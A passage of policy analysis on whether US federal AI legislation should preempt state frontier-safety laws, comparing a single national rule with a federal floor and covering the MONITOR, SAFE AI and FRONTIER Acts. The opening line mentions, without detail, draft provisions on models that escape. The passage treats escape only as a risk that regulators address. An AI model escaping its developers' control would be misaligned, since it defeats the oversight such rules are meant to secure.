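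Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on security and on models that escape. Its defenders could also argue that a court hearing would protect a company from the kind of order Anthropic received in June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

By December, the main federal bills had dropped this trade. Hashim and colleagues found that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place.

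### One national rule or a federal floor

One argument for a single national rule is that developers usually release the same model everywhere, so if states set conflicting rules for training or testing, developers must satisfy all of them or withdraw from some states. In his draft of a federal statute, Ball warns that a patchwork of state laws would discourage innovation, fragment safety practices and burden startups and open-source developers in particular. The national government is also better placed to judge threats to national security. Bullock, who opposed the Great American AI Act draft as written, agrees that federal agencies have far more capacity than states to write and enforce technical rules. Illinois's law, for example, requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them.

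With a federal floor, every developer would have to meet a national minimum, and states could require more. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged the Senate to take this approach and not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. States have also acted faster than Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer of 2026 but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Much of the Great American AI Act's transparency section came almost word for word from California's SB 53. A bar on state laws would have removed the source of such ideas as models were becoming more dangerous.

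Congress has been divided over preempting state AI laws more by what states would get in return than by party. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock thought it would be reasonable to replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with stronger federal ones, but not to preempt every state law on AI development.

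The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws are already similar. It would become stronger if states began to require incompatible tests or issue their own release licenses. Congress could address that problem by letting developers submit the same test results in every state, while still allowing states to impose larger fines or stricter liability. Differences in fines and liability change what a developer pays after a violation or an accident, but don't force it to build a different model for each state.

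The three-year preemption of state laws in the Great American AI Act draft would have begun on the day of enactment. If the federal rules took 18 months to take effect, as most of SAFE's would, developers would spend half of those three years under neither state nor federal rules. If Congress does preempt state laws, it could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty is in force.
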